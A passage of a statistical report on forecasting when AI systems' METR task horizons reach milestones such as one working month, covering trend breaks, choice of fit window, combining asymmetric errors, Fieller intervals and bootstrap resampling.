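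For the compute multiplier, the largest F is 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the artificial series match it. From then on the multiplier doubles every 3.0 months instead of every 14.0. The same runs also give a second score, the quality of the final result regardless of the computing time used. The largest F for that score is 7.2, at the same date. With 17 systems and a break date fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 would give a p-value of about 0.008, which is strong evidence by most standards. After allowing for the search over dates, the p-value is 0.12, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. The comparison also shows that a real break can appear under one scoring method and not under another.

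Even when a trend clearly breaks, the date of the break is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs, the date with the largest F statistic was 11 December in only 48% of the samples, and the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. With the break date held fixed, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date again in every sample widens the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is of the narrower kind, because it treats the 2023 start date as fixed.

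The evidence for a break in METR's own series is weaker. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006, and took this as a sign that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster. The result held with continuous instead of pass-or-fail scoring. But it rests on one model, and a single jump followed by growth at the old pace would look the same. If the errors of the 12 frontier models in the study were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of at least one lying that far from the trend by luck. The period since the start of 2024 contained only seven frontier models. Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the faster growth was noise, and recommended a formal test for a change in slope if it continued.

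A different dataset supports the possible acceleration in METR's trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They searched for a break in the index's trend and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. They note that the date and size fit METR's possible change from seven months per doubling to four, a factor of 1.75. This agreement makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the acceleration. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because both series track largely the same AI systems, and an unusual run of releases would affect both.

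### Arguments for a long window and a short one

The case for a short window is that the old data may describe a process that has ended. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make models act as agents over many steps. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the faster growth. If it is, the pace of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has little bearing on 2027, and including those models biases the slope downward. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats the enlarged suite as confirmation of the speed-up, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and points to the similar bend in Epoch's index.

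The same post nevertheless expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning could grow very fast while it used a small share of training compute, but it can't keep growing that fast once it uses a large share. Kwa and colleagues had also said that agent training might be a one-time gain, although they thought it more likely to speed up the trend overall. A commenter on the post saw signs of a slowdown in METR's 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly until o3 and then return to their earlier slope. Others suspected that noise had lifted the latest 50% horizons. Fitting the trend over a long window averages fast and slow phases, which is useful if more of both are likely.

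METR's early work gives another reason to fit the trend over a long period. Before the 2025 paper, its researchers measured nine models from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added, those models gave a doubling time of about six months, but the models from 2024 alone gave about three months. Kwa and colleagues considered extrapolation from such a short period too fragile, so they built 66 very short tasks that let them measure systems back to GPT-2. The trend since 2023, extended backwards, matched the older models' results within the margin of error.

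The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason for caution about the fastest figure too. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the enlarged suite, so the horizons of later systems still had to rise through most of that range.

The recent pace is the better guide to a milestone one or two doublings away, but the long-run average deserves more weight for one ten doublings away, because the fast phase would have to last for years. If growth continues at 88.6 days per doubling until the end of 2026 and then slows abruptly to 196.5 days, the running example's crossover date moves only from 7 February to 26 March 2027, because 4.5 of the 4.97 doublings are complete before the slowdown. If the slowdown comes at the end of June 2026, the date is early November 2027.

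For the running example, which lies between those cases, the window since 2023 is a reasonable central choice. It contains both the slow growth after GPT-4 and the faster growth since, and it is the only one of the three for which METR's note gives an interval on the enlarged suite. The other two windows should still get some weight, though how much is a judgement and not an estimate. If a forecaster gives them a quarter each and the window since 2023 half, the choice of window alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.81 doublings a year to the growth rate. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, contributes about 0.29.

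## How the two errors combine into a lopsided range of dates

The starting level and the doubling time each have their own interval, but a forecast should give one range of dates that allows for both. The algebra for combining them also shows which error matters more for a given milestone and whether the range extends further towards early or late dates. Results below without a cited source are this report's own calculations from METR's published estimates.

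### Two errors in one formula

Write n for the doublings to go and D for the doubling time, so the crossover comes n × D days after the starting date. Suppose the true starting level is ε doublings above the estimate and the true doubling time is δ days longer than the estimate. The trend then has n − ε doublings to go, at D + δ days each:

(n − ε) × (D + δ) = nD − εD + nδ − εδ

The first term on the right is the original forecast. The second is the effect of the level error. If the true level is one doubling below the estimate, the date moves one doubling time later, whatever the value of n. Uncertainty about the milestone level has the same effect. The third term is the effect of the error in the doubling time, which is multiplied by n because it recurs in every remaining doubling. In the running example, with 4.97 doublings left, a doubling time that is ten days too short makes the date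 about 50 days too early.

The last term is the product of the two errors. With a typical error of 0.54 doublings in the level and 14 days in the doubling time, it comes to about a week. First-order formulas leave it out, which gives

σ_T² ≈ D² σ_ℓ² + n² σ_D² − 2nD × cov(ℓ, D)

Here σ_T, σ_ℓ and σ_D are the standard errors of the time to the crossover, the starting level (in doublings) and the doubling time (in days). The covariance, cov(ℓ, D), is zero if the errors in the starting level and the doubling time are independent. If levels that are too high tend to come with doubling times that are too short, the covariance is negative, and the minus sign in front of it makes σ_T larger.

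Statisticians call this the Taylor or delta method. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) treats the point where a fitted line reaches a given value as a ratio of two estimates, which for a forecaster are the number of doublings left and the growth rate. In his simulations, the method was a very good approximation as long as the error in the denominator was small compared with the denominator.

In the running example, the level's standard error of 0.54 doublings equals 70 days at 130.8 days per doubling. The interval for the doubling time (107 to 161 days) gives a standard error of 13.8 days per doubling, or 68 days over 4.97 doublings. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(70² + 68²), or 98 days, and the 95% range is 192 days on either side of 5 September 2027.

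The total is well below the simple sum of 138 days because independent errors often partly cancel. This also means that improving just one of the two inputs narrows the range only slightly. If METR measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 perfectly, the range would still extend about 134 days to each side.

### Which error matters more

The doubling time contributes more than the starting level when nσ_D is larger than Dσ_ℓ. Rearranged, the rule is that the doubling time dominates once

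doublings to go > (error of the level in doublings) / (relative error of the doubling time)

The running example sits almost exactly at this threshold. Other inputs from the previous two sections give quite different thresholds.

| Inputs | Error of the level (doublings) | Relative error of the doubling time | Threshold (doublings to go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and trend since 2023, old suite | 0.89 | 13% | 7.0 |
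| Opus 4.5 and trend since 2023, enlarged suite | 0.54 | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Line fitted to seven models | 0.33 | 9% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5, enlarged suite, with the choice of fit window | 0.54 | 31% | 1.7 |

The last row combines METR's interval for the growth rate with the spread between the three fit windows, using the weights from the end of the previous section. When the choice of window is included as an error, the doubling time is the larger source of uncertainty for any milestone more than about two doublings away.

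The o1 example from Kwa and colleagues follows the same pattern. Doubling the doubling time delayed the milestone by 4.8 years, while halving the starting level delayed it by 0.6 years. The first delay was eight times as long as the second because o1 was eight doublings away from the milestone. For a milestone two doublings away, it would be only twice as long.

The comparison also uses a factor of two for both errors, which is ordinary for a single horizon but far outside the 19% error bars on the doubling time. A 19% error in the doubling time moves the date by 0.9 years over eight doublings. For o1, the doubling time still matters more than the level, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of eight.

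### Near and far milestones

The calculation so far treats both intervals as symmetric, but neither is. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 was really 729 minutes, the crossover comes 155 days earlier, and if it was 170 minutes, it comes 119 days later. The earlier shift is larger because METR's interval for the horizon extends further above its estimate than below it. For the doubling time, the later shift is larger. The crossover comes 118 days earlier at 107 days per doubling and 150 days later at 161 days.

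A simple way to combine uneven errors is to add their squares separately on each side and take the square root. The two asymmetries then nearly cancel, giving an error of √(155² + 118²), or 195 days, on the early side and √(119² + 150²), or 192 days, on the late side.

This happens only because of how far away the milestone is. The table repeats the calculation for a milestone one doubling above the starting level and for a very distant one, 125 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. In each pair of numbers, the first is how many days earlier the crossover could be, and the second is how many days later.

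| | One doubling (10.7 hours) | One working month (167 hours) | 125 work-years (250,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings to go | 1 | 4.97 | 15.5 |
| Crossover date | 4 April 2026 | 5 September 2027 | 16 June 2031 |
| Effect of the level error | 155 / 119 | 155 / 119 | 155 / 119 |
| Effect of the doubling-time error | 24 / 30 | 118 / 150 | 369 / 469 |
| Combined | 157 / 123 | 195 / 192 | 401 / 484 |
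| Range of dates | 29 October 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 22 February 2027 to 15 March 2028 | 11 May 2030 to 12 October 2032 |

For the near milestone, error in the starting level accounts for almost the whole range, so the range leans early. It begins four weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 because METR's interval for the model includes horizons above 10.7 hours, which means the trend may already have passed the milestone. For the distant milestone, this error is minor, and the range leans late by nearly three months.

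With these inputs, the range of dates becomes lopsided in the opposite direction beyond 5.3 doublings, or about 217 hours of work. A balanced range for one milestone therefore doesn't mean that the range for another will be balanced.

All three ranges use only the intervals that METR published for one fit window. For 125 work-years, the doubling times from the other two windows give August 2029 and March 2034, both well outside the range in the table.

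### Why squaring each side is only an approximation

*Asymmetric Errors* (Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev, 2024) says that physicists commonly combine uneven errors by adding the positive and negative errors separately in quadrature, and that this is wrong. Its argument rests on the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent errors becomes symmetric whatever the shape of each. But if all the errors have the same lopsided shape, adding the squares on each side preserves that shape, no matter how many errors there are.

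*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) considers two background counts of 4 and 5 events, with errors of +2.35/−1.68 and +2.58/−1.92. Adding the squares on each side and taking the square root gives errors of +3.49/−2.55 for the total. But the total is itself a count of 9 events, and the method used for the two separate counts gives it errors of +3.34/−2.68, so the shortcut exaggerates the asymmetry.

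Barlow and colleagues recommend adding the mean, the variance and the third central moment (which measures skewness) instead, because these do add up for independent errors. The analyst chooses a type of curve to represent each uneven error, works out its three moments, sums them across the errors, and finds the curve of the same type that has those totals. For two errors of +1.5/−0.5, the shortcut gives +2.12/−0.71, which is still three to one. With the simplest curve, two half-Gaussians joined at the median, the moments give +1.93/−0.97, or about two to one. The median of the total is also 0.41 above the sum of the two medians, a shift the shortcut leaves out.

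The shortcut does little harm in these examples because the two errors are skewed in opposite directions. For the working month, the mean shifts by less than a day. For 125 work-years, the half-Gaussian curves give a range from 403 days early to 480 days late, compared with 401 and 484 in the table. A forecaster should be more careful when all the large errors are skewed the same way, as they would be if both the doubling time and a correction to it had long upper tails.

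The longer side of an interval can also be misread, because an instrument's errors and the confidence interval for the true value are lopsided in opposite directions. Barlow and colleagues imagine an instrument whose readings fall up to about 1 unit below the true value or about 5 units above it. If it reads 11.7, the true value is unlikely to be much higher, because the instrument rarely reads far too low, but it could easily be 5 units lower. The instrument's errors are therefore +5/−1, while the confidence interval for the true value is +1/−5.

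METR's bootstrapped horizons for Opus 4.5 extend further above 320 minutes than below, which suggests that such a measurement can be too high by more than it can be too low. Reflecting the interval around 320 minutes on a logarithmic scale would put the true horizon between 140 and 602 minutes. The level error would then move the date up to 119 days earlier or 155 days later. Both errors would therefore extend further late than early, and the combined range would run from 168 days early to 216 days late.

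Full reflection probably overcorrects here. It assumes that measurements scatter the same way whatever the true horizon is, but the long upper side comes partly from the shortage of very long tasks, and that shortage affects a model with a true horizon of 140 minutes much less. The right answer is somewhere between the two versions, which differ by less than four weeks at either end.

### The long late tail

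Uncertainty in the doubling time usually stretches the range of dates further late than early, because the time to reach a milestone is inversely proportional to the growth rate. At 4 doublings a year, 12 doublings take 3 years. At 3 a year they take 4 years, at 2 a year 6 years, and at 1 a year 12 years. Each step lowers the growth rate by the same amount, but the added delay grows from 1 year to 2 and then 6.

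The range of dates is modestly lopsided if the growth rate is known to within 10%, as in METR's interval for the trend since 2023, and much more lopsided if uncertainty from the choice of fit window is included. The previous section estimated that window choice contributes 0.81 doublings a year to the uncertainty in the growth rate and METR's interval about 0.29. Combined, they give an uncertainty of 0.86 around a central rate of 2.79 doublings a year. If the error is normal, meaning symmetric and bell-shaped, the 95% interval for the rate is 1.11 to 4.48 doublings a year. The 4.97 doublings needed to reach a working month then take between 405 and 1,640 days, with a central value of 650. The range extends 245 days below the central value and 990 days above it, although the error in the growth rate is symmetric.

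The median growth rate gives the median date, because half the possible rates are faster and give earlier dates, and half are slower and give later ones. The mean date, however, is later than the date given by the mean growth rate. If growth rates of 2 and 4 doublings a year are equally likely, 12 doublings take either 6 years or 3, for a mean of 4.5 years. The mean growth rate of 3 doublings a year would give 4 years.

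For small errors, the mean time exceeds the median by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the relative error in the growth rate. A relative error of 10.5% adds 1.1%, or a week in the running example, and a relative error of 31% adds at least 9%, or two months. A forecaster who reports the mean of many simulated dates will therefore give a later date than one who reports the median, even with identical assumptions.

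In some cases the mean does not exist. *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves that if a quantity has a positive probability density at zero, the density of its reciprocal falls only as the inverse square for large values. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) derives the same slow decline for the ratio of two normal variables. With this decline, waits of 200 to 400 years are about half as likely as waits of 100 to 200 years but twice as long, so they add just as much to the mean. Waits of 400 to 800 years add the same amount again, as does each later doubling, so the sum grows without limit.

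For the normal growth rate above, each of these steps adds only about three days. An analyst who averages a simulation would probably notice nothing until a draw landed near zero. A single draw of 0.01 doublings a year puts the milestone 497 years away and shifts the average of 10,000 draws by 18 days. Another run would give a different average, and a longer run would not fix this. About six in 10,000 draws would fall below zero, and these are even worse for an average, because they describe a trend that never reaches the milestone but the formula turns them into dates in the past.

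*Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments* (Vila, Nakano and Castro, 2026) gives the exact condition for the reciprocal of the growth rate to have a finite mean. Suppose the growth rate is always positive, and the probability that it is below t shrinks in proportion to t^α as t approaches zero. The mean of the reciprocal is finite only if α is greater than 1. A normal distribution cut off at zero has α equal to 1, so the mean of the reciprocal is infinite even with the negative rates removed. If the density falls to zero in proportion to the rate, α is 2 and the mean is finite.

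No data on AI progress could tell a forecaster which of these is right, because even the slowest of METR's fit windows has a growth rate of 1.86 doublings a year, far from zero. The mean date therefore depends on an untestable assumption, while the median hardly does. Franz notes that analysts can still state a "pseudo" mean if the denominator is far from zero, by excluding values close to zero. This works if the error comes from METR's interval alone, which puts the growth rate more than nine standard errors from zero. Once the error includes the choice of window, the growth rate is just over three standard errors from zero, and it is safer to report the median and a range.

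The assumed shape also affects the late end of an ordinary 95% range. If the logarithm of the growth rate is normal instead of the rate itself, with the same central value and the same relative error of 31%, the 4.97 doublings take between 355 and 1,189 days. The late end comes 15 months sooner than before. Differences like this are a good reason to calculate with at least two shapes, as Barlow and colleagues strongly recommend.

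The logarithmic version seems more credible here. The other version gives a 2.5% probability to doubling times above 330 days, though even the slowest fit window gives only 196.5 days. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is also close to what a symmetric error in the logarithm would produce, since the estimate is 1.22 times the lower end and the upper end is 1.23 times the estimate.

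Adding the level error to the logarithmic version gives a range for the working-month milestone of October 2026 to March 2029. This range is more than twice as wide as the one based on METR's intervals alone. It extends 333 days before the central estimate and 552 days after it, whereas the narrower range, which leaves out the choice of window, is nearly symmetric.

### Pairing the extremes

Building a best case from the favourable ends of both intervals and a worst case from the unfavourable ends is a shortcut that gives a wider range than adding squares. In the running example, a horizon of 729 minutes and a doubling time of 107 days give 3 January 2027. A horizon of 170 minutes and a doubling time of 161 days give 28 June 2028. This range is 542 days, 40% more than the 387 days from adding squares.

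The forecaster has labelled the wider range 95%, but it is roughly a 99.4% range. Each end of a 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond it. If the errors are independent, the chance that the horizon is above 729 minutes and the doubling time is also below 107 days is 2.5% of 2.5%, or one in 1,600. Some less extreme pairs also give dates beyond the ends of the range, so the total chance of a date outside it is about 0.6%.

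Setting both errors to their extremes at once exaggerates the width of the range most when the errors are about equal, as they are here. For a milestone one doubling away, or 15 doublings away, one error is much larger than the other, so the exaggeration is smaller. The exaggeration also grows with the number of errors. Four independent errors of equal size, all set to their extremes, give a range twice as wide as it should be.

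Best and worst cases are still useful if the forecaster presents them as scenarios. Pairing the extremes would also give the right 95% range if the two errors always occurred together. That assumption is closer to the truth for a fitted line than for the running example.

### Errors that move together

In the running example, the starting level is one model's measurement. If a forecaster starts from the fitted line instead, the level and the slope come from the same regression, and the error in the level at the end of the data tends to have the same sign as the error in the slope.

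A fitted line always passes through the point at the average date and average level of the data, so an error in the slope swings the line around that point like a seesaw. If the slope is too steep, the line is also too high at the latest date. Both errors make the crossover too early. If the slope is too shallow, the line ends too low, and both make it too late. The covariance between the level at date x₀ and the slope b is

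cov(level at x₀, b) = s² (x₀ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average date and s is the scatter around the line. It is zero at the average date and grows steadily from there, so it is largest where forecasters usually start.

The line fitted to seven models in the previous sections gives the size of the effect. On the release date of Opus 4.5, the line is at 297 minutes, with a standard error of 0.33 doublings, and its slope has a relative error of 9.3%. The correlation between the two errors is 0.73. One working month is 5.08 doublings above 297 minutes, which takes 701 days at 138 days per doubling.

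Treating the errors as independent gives a standard error of 79 days for the crossover. Including the covariance gives 103 days, 30% more. The correct 95% range, at 2.57 standard errors to each side, extends 265 days each way. Assuming independence gives only 204 days, which in this case makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

Starting the extrapolation at the average date of the data removes the covariance term. For the seven models that date is late November 2024, when the line is at 48.5 minutes. The level there has a standard error of only 0.23 doublings, and its error is independent of the slope error. But the milestone is now 7.69 doublings away, so the slope error counts more, and the standard error of the crossover date is again 103 days. A forecaster who starts at the end of the data and ignores the covariance uses the shorter distance but leaves out part of the error,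 so the resulting standard error is too small.

Some errors shift every model's horizon by the same number of doublings, as an unusually easy sample of tasks might. These errors add to the error in the level but create no covariance between the level and slope errors. They don't show up in the scatter around the line, so the forecaster has to add them to the level error separately.

The running example still has some of this problem, because Opus 4.5 supplies the starting level and also helps determine the slope. In the seven-model fit, overstating its horizon by one doubling makes the slope about 6% too steep. Over 4.97 doublings, this shifts the crossover date by a total of 1.3 doubling times instead of one. If all the measurement error were specific to Opus 4.5, the 95% range would extend about 221 days to each side instead of 192. Some of that error is shared with the other models and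 doesn't tilt the line, so the true figure is probably between the two.

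## Computing the interval from the data

The formulas in the previous section treat the errors as small and describe each by one or two widths. With a computer, a forecaster can instead calculate a date for each of thousands of plausible versions of the data and see how widely the dates spread. A forecaster who has the individual measurements can also calculate an exact interval from the regression, which also shows when no finite late date exists. The choice of method depends mostly on how much of the data the forecaster has. All results below for the running example, the fitted lines and the invented data are this report's own calculations.

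### Simulating from published intervals

A simulation needs only an estimate and an interval for the starting level and for the doubling time.

1. Draw two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Convert z₁ into a starting level.
3. Convert z₂ into a doubling time.
4. Put both into the crossover formula and record the date.
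5. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the dates. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% range, and the 5,000th is the median.

The two conversions should reproduce the published intervals. This is easy for the doubling time, because the METR (2026) interval of 107 to 161 days around 130.8 is nearly symmetric in ratios. Multiplying 130.8 by e^(0.104 × z₂) reproduces the interval to within a day.

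The interval for the starting level is uneven even in doublings. It extends U = 1.19 doublings above the estimate of 320 minutes and L = 0.91 below. One smooth curve that passes through all three points is

shift in doublings = k × (e^(c × z₁) − 1), with c = ln(U/L) / 1.96 and k = U × L / (U − L)

The shift is U at z₁ = 1.96, −L at z₁ = −1.96, and zero at z₁ = 0. For the running example, c is 0.135 and k is 3.94. If U and L are equal, the formula doesn't work, and the shift is z₁ × U / 1.96 instead. A cruder alternative multiplies z₁ by U/1.96 when z₁ is positive and by L/1.96 when it is negative. The choice between the two methods doesn't matter here, because each end of the range differs by at most about two days.

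To include a correlation ρ between the errors, the forecaster replaces z₂ with ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂ before step 3. If high levels tend to come with short doubling times, ρ is negative. A value of about −0.3 corresponds to the previous section's upper limit for the running example, in which all the measurement error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon also tilts the trend line.

A simulation can also include uncertainty about which fit window to use. In each round, the forecaster picks a window at random, weighted by how plausible each one is, then draws a doubling time for that window. The table's last row uses probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for the windows since 2019, 2023 and 2024. It assumes the same relative error for all three because METR gives no interval for the 2024 window.

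| Version | Early end (2.5%) | Median | Late end (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 23 March 2028 |
| Correlation of −0.3 | 10 February 2027 | 2 September 2027 | 23 April 2028 |
| Fit window drawn at random | 15 November 2026 | 31 August 2027 | 1 February 2029 |

These dates come from numerical integration, which gives the values that a very long simulation would approach. With 10,000 draws, each end of the range in the first row would typically be off by about three days, which is negligible. That range is close to the one from adding squares, 22 February 2027 to 15 March 2028. The simulation is more useful for the third row, where the errors are large and come in three clusters.

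The main weakness of this procedure is that it returns a plausible-looking range even when the inputs leave out a source of uncertainty. More draws make the range more exact but don't correct the omission. A forecaster can at least test the tails by repeating the run with a different distribution shape. If an end of the range moves by months, as it did in the previous section when a normal growth rate replaced a lognormal one, the assumed shape rather than the data determines that end.

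### Inverting the fitted line

A forecaster who has the individual horizons and release dates can compute the interval directly from the regression. Statisticians call this inverse prediction or calibration, because the forecaster knows the level and wants the date, the reverse of the usual regression problem. The standard solution comes from E. C. Fieller. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) restates it from his 1954 paper.

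The idea is to test every possible date in turn. Let N be the number of systems, x̄ and ȳ their average date and average level (in base-2 logarithms), b the slope, s the scatter around the line and S the sum of squared distances of the dates from x̄. At a candidate date x the fitted line has height ȳ + b(x − x̄). If m is the milestone level, also in base-2 logarithms, the date stays in the interval as long as the line's height there doesn't differ significantly from m:

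[ȳ + b(x − x̄) − m]² ≤ t² s² [1/N + (x − x̄)²/S]

The number t is the usual multiplier for the chosen confidence level, such as 2.57 for 95% with seven systems. The resulting set contains the true crossover date if and only if the inequality holds at that date. If the scatter is normal and equally large everywhere, that happens in exactly 95% of samples, however few systems there are.

Now write u for x − x̄ and d for m − ȳ, the number of doublings from the average level to the milestone. The standard error of the slope is SE(b) = s/√S. Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality:

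(b² − t² SE(b)²) u² − 2bd u + (d² − t² s²/N) ≤ 0

The interval has two finite ends exactly when the first coefficient is positive. This happens if and only if the slope b is statistically significant, meaning it is more than t standard errors from zero.

If the coefficient of u² is positive, the quadratic opens upwards, so it is above zero for all very early and very late dates, and the interval excludes them. The quadratic is below zero at u = d/b, because the line meets the milestone there and the left side of the original inequality is zero. It therefore crosses zero once on each side of that point, and the interval is the finite range of dates between the crossings.

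If the coefficient is negative instead, the quadratic opens downwards and is below zero for every sufficiently distant date, so the set includes all of those dates. If the coefficient is zero, the quadratic reduces to a straight line and the set is a half-line, or every date if d is also zero. The set is unbounded in all of these cases, so the interval is bounded if and only if the slope differs significantly from zero.

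When the slope is significant, the two ends are at

u = [d/b ± (t s/b) × √((d/b)²/S + (1 − g)/N)] / (1 − g), where g = t² SE(b)²/b²

Dividing by 1 − g moves the middle of the interval further from x̄ than the point estimate d/b, so for a future milestone the late side is longer than the early side. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban point out in *investr* that setting g to zero gives the symmetric interval of the delta method. Their software package of the same name calculates both intervals. In their example, which infers the arsenic content of a water sample from a field test, the two methods agree to the third digit because the slope is very well determined.

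For the line fitted to seven models on METR's enlarged suite, g is 0.057 and the central date is 26 October 2027. The delta method gives 265 days on each side. Fieller's method gives 217 days before and 346 after, or 23 March 2027 to 6 October 2028. With only the five models from 2025, g rises to about 0.3, the central date is in June 2027, and the range is from autumn 2026 to late 2029.

These intervals are for the date when the trend line crosses 167 hours. A forecaster may instead want an interval for the date at which a particular new system would measure 167 hours, which has to allow for the scatter of individual systems around the line. Adding 1 to the 1/N term in Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's formula accounts for this scatter. For the seven models, the interval then runs from 292 days before the central date to 421 days after it.

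*Interval Estimation in Calibration Models* (Fox, 1991) extends the method to regressions with several predictors, which would suit a forecaster who predicts horizons from training compute as well as date. Fox fitted a model of gasoline yield to 31 of 32 records and used it to infer a temperature for the remaining one. The 95% interval, 133 to 212, contained the true value of 190.

Fieller's method assumes that the trend is straight and that each system's distance from the line is an independent draw. As with the delta method, the forecaster has to separately add any errors shared by all the horizons. The best way to check the assumptions is to plot the distances against release date. If the early and late systems lie above the line and the middle ones below it, the trend is bending upwards, and the interval's coverage is no longer exactly 95%.

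### An example with no late end

Suppose a lab has tested four AI systems, released one year apart, and found horizons of 2, 8, 8 and 32 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 1, 3, 3 and 5. The milestone is 512 minutes, which has a base-2 logarithm of 9.

The average date is year 1.5 and the average level is 3. The milestone is six doublings above the average level and the slope is 1.2 doublings a year, so the line reaches the milestone five years after the average date, at year 6.5. The four points lie 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 doublings from the line. The squares of these distances sum to 0.8, and dividing by N − 2 gives s² = 0.4. Since S is 5, the standard error of the slope is √(0.4/5), or 0.283.

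With four points the 95% multiplier is 4.30, so the slope's own interval is 1.2 ± 1.217, which just includes zero. The first coefficient of the quadratic is 1.44 − 1.481 = −0.041, and the inequality becomes

−0.041u² − 14.4u + 34.1 ≤ 0

This holds for every u above 2.36 and every u below −353. The 95% set therefore begins in year 3.9, less than a year after the last system, and has no upper limit. It also contains all dates more than about 350 years before the first system. A forecaster can discard these dates, which correspond to a very slightly falling line that would have been at 512 minutes centuries ago.

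At 90% confidence, the multiplier is 2.92, the coefficient is positive, and the range runs from year 4.4 to year 17.6. Raising the confidence level to 95% moves the late end to infinity. The delta method's 95% range is finite, from year 1.3 to year 11.7, but it starts before the lab had tested systems with horizons of 8 and 32 minutes, both far below the milestone.

von Luxburg and Franz explain the infinite end with a picture. Plot the growth rate on the horizontal axis and the doublings to go on the vertical one. The estimates are a single point, and the slope of the line from the origin to that point is the time to the milestone. The uncertainty is an ellipse around the point, and the two lines from the origin that just touch it give the ends of the interval. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where growth is zero, the steeper line tips past vertical and the waiting time has no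 upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin itself, a line in any direction hits it, and the data rule out no date at all.

Switching to a method that always returns two dates is not a safe way to avoid an infinite late end. Franz reports a theorem that any method that can't produce unbounded limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. In one published dataset that he recalculated, Fieller's upper limit was 498 while every other method put it below 10, because the denominator was only just significant. Infinite ranges count towards the 95%, so a forecaster who publishes a range only when it is finite will be right less often than claimed.

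Franz's rule of thumb is that the delta method and ordinary bootstraps are safe for 95% intervals if the standard error of the denominator, here the growth rate, is less than a third of its value. The standard error is 9% of the growth rate for the seven-model line, well within the limit. It is 24% for the invented data, which also meets the rule, but the rule assumes larger samples. With only four points the limit falls to 1/4.30, or 23%, and the invented data narrowly exceed it.

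### Resampling families, tasks, runs and systems

Both procedures so far start from horizons that have already been estimated. METR's hierarchical bootstrap starts from the individual passes and failures, resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. In each round, METR also recalculates the weights, which reduce the influence of large families, and refits the success curve. To get a date, a forecaster also fits the trend line in each round and records when it reaches the milestone. The line's level and slope come from the same resampled data, so the dates reflect the correlation between them without a separate estimate of it.

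Each layer of resampling represents one way the data could have come out differently. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Tasks in a family resemble one another, so a system that passes one will often pass the rest. Drawing whole families accounts for this. If every system either passed all the tasks in a family or failed them all, the 230 tasks would carry no more information than 80, and an interval computed as if the tasks were independent would be about 40% too narrow, assuming the families were equally large.

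METR could also have written different tasks within the same families, and resampling the tasks accounts for that. Resampling the attempts accounts for luck on a given task. METR typically runs eight attempts per task, and a system with an even chance of success will often pass three or five of them instead of exactly four.

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system to get intervals on individual horizons. A forecaster who wants an interval for the trend should draw the same task families and tasks for all systems in each round. Errors that the systems share leave the slope unchanged, but separate draws would treat them as independent. In the seven-model fit, independent errors of half a doubling in every horizon would give the slope a standard error of about 8%.

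These layers all keep the same AI systems in the data. But developers could have released a somewhat better or worse model in a given month, or none, so the forecaster also draws the systems with replacement. The interval then accounts for the scatter around the trend line, which resampling tasks and attempts mostly misses.

The extra layer is unreliable when there are few systems. About 9% of samples from the seven models contain neither version of GPT-4, so the slope in those rounds depends only on data from 2025. A histogram of the dates will show the problem as separate clusters or a long tail. Some rounds may produce a flat or falling line. The forecaster should record those rounds as "never" and sort them after the latest date. If they make up more than 2.5% of the total, the 95% range has no finite upper limit, which is the bootstrap's nearest equivalent to Fieller's unbounded case.

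Franz also describes a bootstrap that can give unbounded limits directly. For a trend line, it would divide the gap between the line and the milestone by the gap's standard error, resample that ratio, and use the result in place of the multiplier t in Fieller's inequality. Unlike Fieller's own method, it doesn't need normal errors. But with fewer than about 15 observations, as in most fits to recent AI systems, all the bootstraps Franz tried covered the true value slightly less often than intended.

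A forecaster might also want to account for noise in the task lengths, which METR's published intervals omit. In METR's March analysis, the standard deviation of this noise, in natural logarithms, is 0.78 for one human attempt, shrinking with the square root of the number of attempts, and 1.05 for an estimated length. But the listed lengths already contain this noise. Multiplying them by random factors adds more, so the resampled horizons of the strongest systems would be too high on average as well as more spread out. This is why METR extrapolated backwards, to less noise, when it tried to correct for the problem.

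### METR's sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues used resampling to estimate the uncertainty in the date of the one-month horizon, with 10,000 perturbations for each source of error. Each source has a row in their chart, with a box spanning the middle half of the dates and whiskers spanning the middle 80%.

| Row | What changes from one perturbation to the next |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the sample |
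| Runs | Which attempts at each task are in the sample |
| Models | Which AI systems are in the sample |
| Weighting and regularization | The analysis settings: 10 combinations, with or without weights for task diversity and with a penalty parameter between 0.01 and 0.2 |
| Baseline noise | Every task length, multiplied by a random factor based on the spread of human times |

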